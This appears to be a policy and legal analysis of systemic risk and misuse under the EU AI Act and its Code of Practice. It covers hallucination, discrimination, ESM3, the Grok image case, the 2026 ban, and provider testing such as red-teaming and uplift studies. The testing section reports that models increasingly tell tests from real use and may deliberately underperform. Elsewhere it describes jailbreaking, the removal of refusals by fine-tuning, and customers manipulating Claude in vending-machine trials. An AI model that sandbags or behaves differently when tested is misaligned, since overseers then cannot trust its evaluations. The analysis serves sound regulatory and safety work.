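Language models sometimes state falsehoods as confidently as facts, which researchers call hallucination. The category reading excludes the resulting risks because earlier language models also hallucinated. The presence reading does not exclude them, because they come from text generation, but the other filters still apply. The level reading is harder to apply because measured error rates tend to fall as models advance.

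A model with a lower error rate can still pose as much risk, because a more advanced model may express its errors more persuasively and attach plausible but misleading sources, making readers more likely to act on them. Hacker and colleagues think this opens, at best, "a narrow road" to treating hallucination as systemic.

Wider use could outweigh a lower error rate. An old model that gets 10% of 10 million answers wrong produces one million errors, while a successor that gets only 2% of a billion answers wrong produces 20 million. Hacker and colleagues rely on wider use to argue that discrimination is a systemic risk. The same argument should apply to hallucination, although they do not make it there.

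Wide use alone probably does not make a risk "specific" to a model's high-impact capabilities. Article 3(65) already mentions reach as one way a risk can affect the market, and a model may have many users simply because it is cheap or comes with a popular phone. The argument that a risk is specific is stronger when people use the model because of its advanced capabilities. If hospitals let a model draft treatment plans only because it has become good enough, harm from its remaining errors follows from its high-impact capabilities.

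Appendix 1.3.2 of the Code lists the tendency to hallucinate, next to "lack of performance reliability", as a potential source of systemic risk. A source of risk is different from the risk itself, and the filters apply, as with other kinds of unreliability, to the large-scale harm that may result. Hallucination itself is therefore probably not a systemic risk, although Hacker and colleagues take the listing as recognition that it may be one. A provider still has to examine it as a possible cause of systemic risk.

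Other parts of the AI Act only partly fill the gap. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to address hallucination in their risk management, but many ordinary chatbots are not high-risk systems.

### Large-scale discrimination

Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk, although the research they review on bias and model size is mixed. Training with human or AI feedback can reduce some explicit biases in larger models, but implicit bias seems to grow with size in some model families, including Llama and GPT. CDT cites research on African-American English in which larger models processed the dialect better but could also show more prejudice against it.

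Such findings make discrimination a stronger candidate for a "specific" risk than hallucination, because the harm in each use may rise with capability, though they do not show that it generally does. Hacker and colleagues therefore also rely on the wider deployment of advanced models and users' greater trust in them, which raises the same doubt about reach. Their conclusion is convincing for a provider that finds more implicit bias in its new model than in older ones, or whose customers let the model screen job applicants because it has become so capable. It is less convincing as a claim about every frontier model.

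### ESM3

Some models fall outside the rules regardless of how "specific" is interpreted. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, helps researchers design new proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model predicts the missing parts. Anyone can download the smallest version, but the company offers the two larger ones only through an online service with safety filters.

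Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing a pathogen and turning it into a weapon. Their judgement is qualitative and not based on experiments, and they acknowledge that other researchers doubt whether current biological tools add much to real-world risk.

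Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines give two rough signs that a model is general-purpose: it was trained with more than 10^23 operations, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, so it lacks the second sign. The Commission included language because it considers that no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities.

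Qureshi and colleagues think the Act itself leaves more room to treat a model like ESM3 as general-purpose. Under Recital 98, models should count as displaying significant generality if they have at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision. The smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. The Act does not make clear, however, whether many tasks within protein science amount to "a wide range of distinct tasks".

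The smallest version, which is the one anyone can download, may also fall short on computation. Qureshi and colleagues report that it took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, but that figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of training data. By that estimate, training the smallest version's 1.4 billion parameters on the 771 billion tokens they report would take about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, which is below the 10^23 mark.

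The Commission can designate a model with systemic risk regardless of its training computation, and the criteria in Annex XIII mention biological sequences as a type of input or output. To designate ESM3, the Commission would first have to accept that it is a general-purpose model. Qureshi and colleagues favour designating ESM3 and revising the guidelines. They also suggest amending the Act to let the Commission designate specialised models directly, which would be slower but more secure. Even if ESM3 came under the rules, the level reading would still require evidence that it helps an attacker markedly more than less advanced models do.

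### How the Code draws the line

The Code gives providers two ways to identify systemic risks, which avoids a choice between the readings. Signatories always treat the four risks specified in Appendix 1.4, such as cyber offence and loss of control, as systemic. They do not first have to show that these risks are specific to high-impact capabilities.

For all other risks, signatories compile a list from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which match the five kinds of negative effect in Article 3(65). They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which are systemic. The examples they must draw on include non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and false content. A signatory must therefore consider discrimination, but may conclude that it fails one of the tests for systemic risk and not assess it further.

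Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the Act lets the companies it regulates make key decisions about what systemic risk includes. The objection fits this part of the Code well, although Samwald and colleagues require good faith in cases of doubt and the AI Office can reject a provider's conclusion.

The early drafts more clearly classed discrimination as a systemic risk. CDT (2024) objected that the words "large-scale" and "illegal" made the first draft's description too narrow, partly because developers might neglect discrimination against small minorities. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among five risks that all signatories had to treat as systemic. It gave the example of widespread use in high-stakes automated decisions and excluded intentional misuse from this category.

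The drafters also published the considerations behind their selection. Besides the conditions in Article 3(65), they considered whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether model providers could meaningfully assess it, and whether existing work had shown how to do so. These are sensible grounds for deciding what to put in a code of practice, but they do not determine whether a risk is systemic in law.

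The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had signatories select risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". An appendix now listed discrimination only for potential consideration. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quotes the drafters' note that risk tiers had become mandatory only for the selected risks. CDT pointed out that a company would therefore not have to define any level of discrimination as unacceptable. The final Code again required signatories to consider such risks, but did not restore discrimination to the list of risks they must always assess.

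### The dispute over fundamental rights

Some of the lawmakers who negotiated the AI Act protested against the March draft. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the responsible Commission vice-president, they call it "crystal clear" that the legislators agreed that systemic risks include risks to fundamental rights. Fortune (2025) reports their complaint that the draft presented mandatory duties as "entirely voluntary".

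The final Code addresses part of that complaint. The letter is also weak evidence of what the Act means, because a court would probably give more weight to the text of Article 3(65) than to what negotiators wrote the following year. That text includes fundamental rights as one kind of negative effect, but a risk with such effects must still pass the filters.

A better argument for including discrimination is that the model's provider is better placed than downstream firms to prevent it. Bias often originates in the model, and CDT notes that downstream providers receive little information about the training data. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. CDT infers that the article would not cover bias inherited from a model. This goes too far, because a recruitment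 firm can test its product's decisions, add checks or choose another model. But it is wasteful for hundreds of firms to repeat tests that the model's provider could run once with better information.

The first argument for a narrow list rests on the word "specific" in the definition of systemic risk. The chairs of the drafting group, in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, call specificity to frontier capabilities the "core component" of that definition. They also cite estimates that hundreds of models may pass the computation threshold within a few years, which would strain any regime designed for a handful of companies. A short list lets providers and the AI Office concentrate on risks that could cause great harm quickly. Moreover, discrimination often depends on how an employer or a bank uses a model, and other laws regulate that use.

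Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the first draft, warns that concentrating on the chosen categories could leave risks with more recent evidence under-resourced. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter CDT signed with the Ada Lovelace Institute and others, argues that model providers must assess all systemic risks, even those that someone else also has a duty to assess. Article 55 supports this, as it contains no exception for risks that another law covers. Overlap with other laws may justify leaving discrimination off the list of specified risks, but it does not allow a provider to ignore discrimination that passes the filters.

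### The Digital Services Act

The EU's earlier Digital Services Act limits such duties in another way. Article 34 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks. It lists four groups of these risks instead of defining the term: illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and effects connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being.

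The list covers "actual or foreseeable negative effects", whether or not they are specific to the most advanced services or affect the Union market. It clearly includes discrimination, since Article 34 refers to the right to non-discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The main limit is on which companies have the duty. Hacker and colleagues would like the AI Act to work similarly, with a broad definition of systemic risk and a separate rule on which models the obligations cover. That rule could still use computation or benchmarks, but a provider whose model it covers could no longer exclude a serious risk because older models pose it too.

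A company may currently have to comply with both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, for example when a large search engine uses a language model to answer questions. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, when a very large platform or search engine contains an AI model, the company is presumed to have met the AI Act's corresponding obligations through its risk management under the Digital Services Act. The presumption fails if significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model.

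False answers about how to vote would normally belong in the search engine's assessment under Article 34. That assessment may well omit the model's ability to help someone design a pathogen, which the AI Act would then require the provider to assess. But somebody has to look for such a risk before anyone can identify it, and a company that relies on the presumption has less reason to look. An initial analysis reported by CDT found that the first published assessments under the Digital Services Act concentrated on risks from users' content and neglected those from the design of the services, including their algorithms. Hacker and colleagues want companies to assess the model and the platform together, because a recommendation algorithm can spread a model's biased or false output to millions of people.

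## Misuse of a product without a single purpose

Many systemic risks arise only if somebody misuses the model. Product safety specialists have dealt with misuse for decades, and usually define it by comparison with the manufacturer's intended use. That comparison is hard to make for a general-purpose AI model, because its provider supplies it for almost any use.

### Misuse in product safety

ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, gives the standard definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". This includes the behaviour of all types of users, such as children and elderly people. The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, has almost the same definition but uses the manufacturer's instructions to determine which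 use is intended.

The General Product Safety Regulation, (EU) 2023/988, covers consumer products and does not define misuse. It treats a product as safe if it poses no more than minimal, acceptable risks under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". The manufacturer of a bookcase therefore only has to ask whether children are likely to climb it, and nobody has to decide whether climbing is use or misuse.

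| Text | What the use is compared with | What the manufacturer or provider must anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | The supplier's intention | "Readily predictable human behaviour" |
| Machinery Regulation | The instructions for use | "Readily predictable human behaviour" |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Nothing, as it does not define misuse | "Normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use" |
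| AI Act, Article 3(13) | The system's intended purpose | "Reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", or interaction with other systems |

The AI Act's definition is probably a little wider, because "readily predictable" suggests behaviour that is easy to predict, whereas a careful company may need to do some research to find out what is reasonably foreseeable. The Act's definition is also circular, since it explains foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour. Its reference to other systems would cover, for example, a scheduling assistant that takes instructions from another firm's AI agent.

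Under Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials. A provider therefore cannot advertise a use and then exclude it from the intended purpose through the instructions.

The purpose of a product determines what counts as misuse. A forklift manufacturer intends the machine to lift pallets, so a warehouse worker who stands on the forks to reach a high shelf is misusing it. The manufacturer can easily predict this, because the forklift is close at hand and a proper platform may be at the other end of the building. The same ride on a mobile work platform would be the intended use, because that machine is made to lift people.

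A manufacturer that foresees a misuse must reduce the danger first through the machine's design, then through protective devices, and only then through warnings. A sticker forbidding people to ride on the forks is therefore a last resort. The ride is still foreseeable with the sticker in place, and if anything the sticker proves that the manufacturer foresaw it.

Article 9 of the AI Act sets up a similar scheme for high-risk AI systems. The provider evaluates the risks of the system's intended use and of its reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then reduces those risks through design where technically feasible, adds controls for the remaining risks, and informs deployers. Teichmann concludes that nobody should deploy a system if even state-of-the-art measures cannot reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

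These duties do not apply yet. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reports in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the 2026 amendment postponed key high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027 for many systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

### Why the definition does not fit models

Articles 3(12), 3(13) and 9 concern AI systems. Article 55 does not use the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and Recital 110 refers to "conditions of misuse" without defining the phrase.

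Applying the definition by analogy would not help much. If a model's purpose is whatever its capabilities allow, no use counts as misuse. If its purpose is limited to the few uses the provider advertises, such as programming and research, then asking it for a birthday poem is misuse.

The problem mostly disappears when a company builds a product with a narrower purpose. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examine recruitment software that uses another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. The software firm must comply with Articles 9 to 15, although it did not train the model. Because the firm can define its product's purpose, it can also define misuse, such as a manager using applicant scores to choose whom to make redundant. But Punzi and colleagues warn that the firm may struggle to get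 the technical information it needs from the model's provider. The provider knows the model well but may know little about the products built on it.

Article 55 does not need a definition of misuse because it starts from harmful effects. The glossary in the European Commission's copy of the Code defines "use" of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors". These actors need not be customers or obey the provider's terms, so the definition would include someone who steals a model's weights and runs them.

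The distinction between use and misuse therefore hardly affects whether a provider must assess a harm. It matters more for choosing safeguards, because a warning that might help a confused user will not stop a determined criminal.

### Possible substitutes for a purpose

Most providers have a usage policy, which lists things that customers agree not to do. Companies write these policies for many reasons, so the list doesn't reliably separate misuse from intended use. A clause that forbids customers from training a competing model protects the provider's business, and breaking it need not endanger anyone. A hospital, on the other hand, may break no rule when it relies on a model for a calculation that the model often gets wrong.

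Another candidate is the model specification. Under Measure 7.1 of the Code, signatories tell the AI Office how they intend the model to operate. They state the principles it should follow, how it should prioritise them, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that the specification is meant to help the AI Office judge whether the provider's safeguards suit the risks, so it should include any detail that could significantly affect those risks. For example, a rule against helping people obtain chemical weapons should make clear whether the model may still give general facts about them.

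A specification describes how a model should behave, not what people should use it for. A model can follow its specification perfectly while a fraudster uses the polite letters it writes to deceive pensioners. Instructions can also differ between products that share a model. Chan notes that the system prompt for the Grok 4 chat service included a principle on political neutrality that was missing from the prompt for developer access to the same model.

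Chan thinks the AI Office should see the system prompts for all of the provider's own products, but generally not those written by downstream developers, because the provider cannot reasonably foresee them before release. A provider can still foresee the main types of developer prompt, though not their exact wording. It should expect, for instance, that some developers will tell the model to play a character with no inhibitions.

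Refusals show more concretely what a provider regards as misuse, but a toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question in the same words. A provider could also narrow what counts as misuse by training its model to refuse less. Under Measure 5.1, refusal training is a safeguard, and a provider must know the dangers before it can decide what the model should refuse.

Appendix 1.3.3(13) of the Code lists "inappropriate use" as a potential source of systemic risk. Its example is using a model for applications that "do not match its capabilities or propensities". This compares the use with what the model can do, which testers can measure and the provider cannot change by redrafting its terms. The example covers a hospital that calculates doses with a model that is weak at arithmetic, but not the poisoner, whose plans may match the model's capabilities.

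Expected use is probably the best substitute for a single purpose. Under Measure 7.1(2), a provider describes how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it. Under Measure 7.3, it also explains its assumptions and uncertainties about that use. Appendix 3.2 requires tests that match the expected context of use. That context includes products that others have built on similar models, if the provider knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. For example, if programming assistants built on a competitor's model can run commands on a company's servers, the provider should generally test its own model with the same access. A statement of expected use is more useful for assessing risk than a statement of what the provider would like people to do, because it is a prediction that evidence can show to be wrong.

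### Whether a provider can narrow its duty by forbidding a use

A provider might argue that once it has forbidden a use, the user is responsible for any resulting harm. The rules on AI systems give this argument some support. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant, Copilot, and someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company may then have changed the system's intended purpose and unknowingly become the provider of a high-risk system.

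Article 25(2), as worded in the European Union's amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), normally requires the original provider of a system to cooperate with a company that turns it into a high-risk system and becomes its new provider. This duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

Article 55 contains no exception for uses that the provider prohibits. If it did, a provider could avoid most of the article's requirements with one sentence forbidding all harmful use. The Code also provides for users who break the rules. Measure 3.5 includes collecting information about breaches of use restrictions and the incidents that follow among its monitoring methods. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards robust enough to withstand people who try to defeat them, and a written prohibition cannot stop someone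 who ignores it.

A prohibition can still lower the risk, and a provider may include this effect in its estimate. Suppose 1,000 people a year would otherwise attempt a certain fraud with a model. If the usage policy deters 300 of them, and the provider detects and blocks 90% of the other 700, 70 remain. The provider can rely on that reduction if it has evidence for the figures, but it cannot assume there will be no fraud just because its policy prohibits it.

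Prohibitions probably work best on organisations with a reputation to protect. A bank may well comply if a provider forbids it to make credit decisions with a model, but a fraudster has little reason to. If anyone can download the model, the provider cannot see most breaches or close the accounts of those responsible.

### Different kinds of misuse

Different kinds of misuse call for quite different safeguards. In malicious use, someone sets out to cause harm, and the model may work exactly as they want. The provider's main defences are to limit access, train the model to refuse harmful requests and monitor for abuse.

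Over-reliance means trusting a model's output more than it deserves. A solicitor who files a model's draft without checking that the cases it cites exist intends no harm and may be using the product for its advertised purpose. Under Article 3(13), this would count as misuse of a system only if the failure to check took the use outside the intended purpose, for example because the instructions required a check. The provider should anticipate over-reliance either way. Links to sources and clear signs of uncertainty may reduce it more than refusals would.

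A user can also give a model a task beyond its competence. If an emergency service uses a model to interpret calls in a language it handles poorly, callers may be harmed even if the staff are careful. This differs from over-reliance, where the model may be good enough for someone who checks its work.

Other people may also modify a model, by fine-tuning it for a new job or training it to stop refusing requests. Modification is often harmless. For example, a security team may remove refusals to test a model's dangerous abilities. Jailbreaking means wording requests to get around the safeguards without changing the model. Under the Code, safeguards should withstand pressure such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Machinery law similarly requires that the guards on a machine not be easy to bypass.

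These kinds of misuse can overlap. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Employees persuaded it to give steep discounts. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The customers were manipulating the model, but in a real business, the owner would also have misused it by giving it a job beyond its competence. A provider that attributed the losses only to manipulation would overlook a weakness in the model.

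### Whether crime is foreseeable behaviour

It is debatable whether deliberate crime counts as "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". The case against starts with the concept's origins in product safety, which has mostly been concerned with accidents. The typical misuser there is a curious child or a worker in a hurry, whereas criminals choose to do harm and look for ways around a design. Thieves have used stolen diggers to tear cash machines out of walls, yet few people would call a digger unsafe for that reason. If crime always counted, the makers of kitchen knives and cameras would have to assess every offence that people commit with them, even though criminal law already deals with the offenders.

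On the other hand, Article 3(13) makes no exception for deliberate acts, and crime is often predictable in the aggregate. A bank can be sure that somebody will try to defraud it next year, even if it does not know who. Legislators evidently think that malice can be foreseeable, since the Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". An opponent could reply that they would not have needed these words if "misuse" already covered malice.

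The comparison with diggers also has two weaknesses. A model may supply expertise that an offender lacks, and can do so for thousands of people at once, whereas a digger provides none. A provider that runs its model as an online service can also monitor requests and block some of them, while the maker of a digger has no comparable control after the sale.

For models with systemic risk, there is little doubt that the assessment has to cover intentional misuse. The concerns in Recital 110, in the European Commission's online edition, include "potential intentional misuse". Two of the Code's four specified risks, those concerning weapons and cyber offence, expressly include lowering the barriers for "malicious actors". Appendix 1.3.3(9) lists the potential number, capacity and motivation of such actors as a source of risk. To assess the risk of a biological attack, for example, a provider has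 to consider that someone may want to carry one out.

Whether reasonably foreseeable misuse includes crime is less settled for AI systems under Article 9. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act gives relatively little attention to the malicious misuse of AI agents, while the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it. The EU's response to a scandal in early 2026 has since strengthened the case for including crime.

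### Grok's sexualised images

In January 2026, many people used xAI's AI system Grok to make sexualised images of real women and girls without their consent. Hacker and colleagues call the case "a nearly perfect example" of a systemic risk that arises when a company builds AI into a large platform, in this case the social network X. Anyone with image-editing software could already make a fake nude, but Grok made it much easier, and X gave users a ready audience.

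Grok's intended purpose does little to explain what went wrong, because Grok is a general assistant that can also make and edit pictures, and undressing somebody in a photograph is technically a kind of picture editing. If xAI's terms prohibited such images, making them would be misuse, but it would be no less foreseeable. The model did what its users asked, so incompetence does not explain the harm either. The case fits malicious use best, although some users probably thought they were joking. The woman in the picture is harmed either way, so a provider should not look only for users who mean to do harm.

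The misuse was foreseeable. Apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes already existed, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the Code, which lists non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material among its examples of risks.

The risk was less clearly systemic under the AI Act. Less advanced image generators can produce similar pictures, so a provider could argue that the risk fails the "specific" test and leave it out of further assessment.

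### The 2026 ban

The amendment addresses this harm directly by prohibiting certain AI systems, however advanced their models are. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, attributes the ban partly to the Grok case. The amendment does not name Grok, but its recitals cite the "widespread use" of systems that generate such material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and that the new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026.

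The prohibitions cover child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. Under the new Article 5(1a), a provider may not place a system on the market or put it into service if either of these conditions holds:

- Generating or manipulating such material is the system's intended purpose.
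- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The ban therefore covers an app if its maker sells it for undressing people, and a general-purpose system if such misuse is foreseeable and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A company may still sell an image generator that some people will predictably try to misuse, as long as its safeguards are adequate. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the amendment, mentions only the safeguards and so obscures the difference between the two conditions.

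Whether a deployer breaks the ban depends only on its purpose. An advertising agency that makes pictures of furniture with a badly protected image generator does not break the ban, and neither does one that produces an intimate image by accident. The rule for deployers would not cover many of the people who used Grok, because Article 3(4) excludes anyone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity. Those people may still have committed crimes under other laws. Under the AI Act, the burden falls mainly on the provider, and the maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

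The Act does not define "reproducible". The term presumably covers a result that a request produces 30 times out of 100, but not one that nobody can obtain again. Grok's images would almost certainly qualify because so many people made them, so if the same thing happened now, the dispute would be about the safeguards.

The European Union lists usage restrictions in recital 12 as one possible safeguard, along with data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A clause in the terms of service would rarely achieve that on its own. Providers must also account for reasonably foreseeable ways of getting round the safeguards.

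The amendment is also the best evidence so far that "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes crime. Article 5(1a) requires providers to take such misuse into account when they choose safeguards against child sexual abuse material, and people who deliberately generate that material are usually committing a crime. Article 3(13) defines the term for the whole Act, so it would be hard to argue that it excludes deliberate crime in Article 9. A court could limit the wider reading to the new ban, but it would need a good reason to give one defined term two meanings.

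Downloadable models will raise harder questions, because the Act does not define "significant technical modification". Suppose a hobbyist removes an image model's safeguards by training it for an evening on a home computer. This takes little effort but greatly changes what the model will produce. If significance depends on effort, the provider may have to make its safeguards hard to remove before it releases the model. If significance depends on the change in output, the provider could release a model whose safeguards almost anyone can remove and still comply with the ban. The effort test fits the purpose of the amendment better, since victims gain little from safeguards that are so easy to remove.

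## How providers identify misuse

The provider of a general-purpose model has to search for misuses because the model has no single purpose from which to list departures. Under the Code's procedure, the provider compiles a list of candidate risks, writes scenarios for those it judges systemic, gathers information from outside the model, tests the model, and monitors how people use it after release.

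### Candidate risks and scenarios

Under Measure 2.1 in the European Commission's copy of the Code, a provider draws its candidate risks from general research, from what it knows about its own and similar models, and from records of serious incidents and near misses. It also considers relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel. Because some of this material comes from later steps, such as monitoring, a new kind of fraud that staff notice with one model should be on the list for the next.

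Measure 2.2 then calls for scenarios, such as the earlier one in which a small group uses a model to exploit a flaw in water utilities' control software and shut down their pumps. The Code does not specify how to construct them, but safety engineers have several methods.

In fault tree analysis, engineers start with the accident and work backwards to what must happen for it to occur. To shut down the pumps, the group must find a flaw, write a working attack, get into the network and avoid detection for long enough. All four steps are necessary, so help with an easy step makes little difference. If the group would find a flaw nine times in ten anyway, even a perfect flaw-finding model raises its overall chance of success by only about 11%. If it could write a working attack only once in 100 attempts, a model that raises this to one in two makes overall success 50 times as likely, other things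 being equal. The provider should therefore concentrate on testing how much its model helps with writing the attack.

A hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry, starts from normal operation. A team goes through a process part by part and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "other than". For a model that writes emails, "more" might suggest someone sending a million of them, and "other than" might suggest someone writing in another person's name.

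Both methods make a team consider possibilities it might have skipped, and they leave a record that a regulator can check. But a fault tree omits any route to harm that the team did not think of. Engineers also developed these methods mainly for accidents, whose causes do not adapt to safeguards. An attacker who finds one route blocked will look for another, so a provider should redraw the tree after choosing its safeguards.

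### Information from outside the model

Measure 3.1 covers information that is not tied to a particular model. The Code's examples include literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels and interviews with members of the public. For the water scenario, a provider might study past attacks on utilities, check whether competitors' models can already find such flaws, and ask plant engineers how long they could run the pumps by hand. The engineers' answer may affect the provider's estimate of the harm's severity more than any result from testing the model.

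Incident databases record what people have done, including misuses that a team of specialists would have dismissed as too crude or too strange. They contain only events that somebody noticed, connected with AI and reported, so the number of entries is a poor guide to how often a misuse happens, and a lack of entries is weak evidence that it never happens.

Expert panels can consider misuses that have not happened yet, but it is hard to know how far to trust their judgment. One way to test it is to ask experts to predict the result of an experiment before it is known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about the outcome of a laboratory trial. A provider could test its own advisers in the same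 way and give more weight to those whose predictions prove accurate. Members of the public can also know things that experts do not. For example, pensioners who receive fraudulent calls every week may have a good idea of which new trick would work on them.

### Testing the model

Under Measure 3.2, providers use the information they have gathered to design tests of the model. The methods include question sets, benchmarks, simulated tasks, adversarial testing and studies with human participants. Independent evaluators also test the model unless an exemption applies.

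Testers can improve a model's score with better instructions, more computing time, useful tools or repeated attempts. If a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A tester who stops after one failed attempt may wrongly conclude that the model cannot carry out the attack.

Appendix 3.2 is meant to prevent this mistake, which it calls under-elicitation. Testers must match the misusers in the scenario. Good instructions and publicly available tools are enough to match amateurs, but matching people who work for a government may take further training of the model, purpose-built software and a large computing budget. Testers must also give the model the tools it will probably have in use.

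These are minimum requirements. The appendix also requires state-of-the-art elicitation in every case, even when the scenario involves amateurs. This is sensible, because a technique that only specialists know at release may be free to download six months later.

Published evidence of compliance is uneven. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had reported about their models with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. Google DeepMind reported giving its model between 10 and 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported testing whether a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the usual refusals could help with weapons. OpenAI also described several techniques but did not always say which tests it had used them in. The institute found no mention of such techniques for models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Those companies may have done the work without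 publishing it, and not all of them have signed the Code, but outsiders cannot tell how far to trust their test results.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes adversarial testing, or red-teaming, of a model that anyone can download. It lists tests by two outside firms, Gray Swan and Irregular, and internal red-teaming by people and automated tools. In the company's own evaluations, Beam refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. The second figure matters because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first.

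A successful attack in a red-teaming exercise proves that a weakness exists, but a series of failed attacks proves much less. The earlier upper bound of about one model failure in 1,000, calculated from 3,000 clean conversations, assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Attackers keep changing their requests until one works, rather than choosing them at random.

Models can also make tests less reliable. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms, but no known method eliminates that risk.

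### Uplift studies

Even an accurate measure of a model's abilities may not show how much the model helps a person. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a novice could turn that knowledge into successful laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

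An uplift study compares people who have access to a model with people who do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word does not specify the study's design, the quantity measured or the direction of the effect. A claim that a model "doubles uplift" is hard to interpret unless it is clear which outcome doubled, for which people, and compared with what.

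*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in this area of biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured the models' usefulness rather than the strength of these safeguards.

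Participants attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals, safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no laboratory instructions. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The group with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed significance. That group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues later pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with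 a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but weaker evidence that the models gave no help. So few people finished that a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, more than half the time. The trial also did not test trained scientists, teams or the much stronger models available at the end of 2026. A provider could cite it as one reason to think that an older model poses little risk when novices use it, but not as a substitute for testing a new model.

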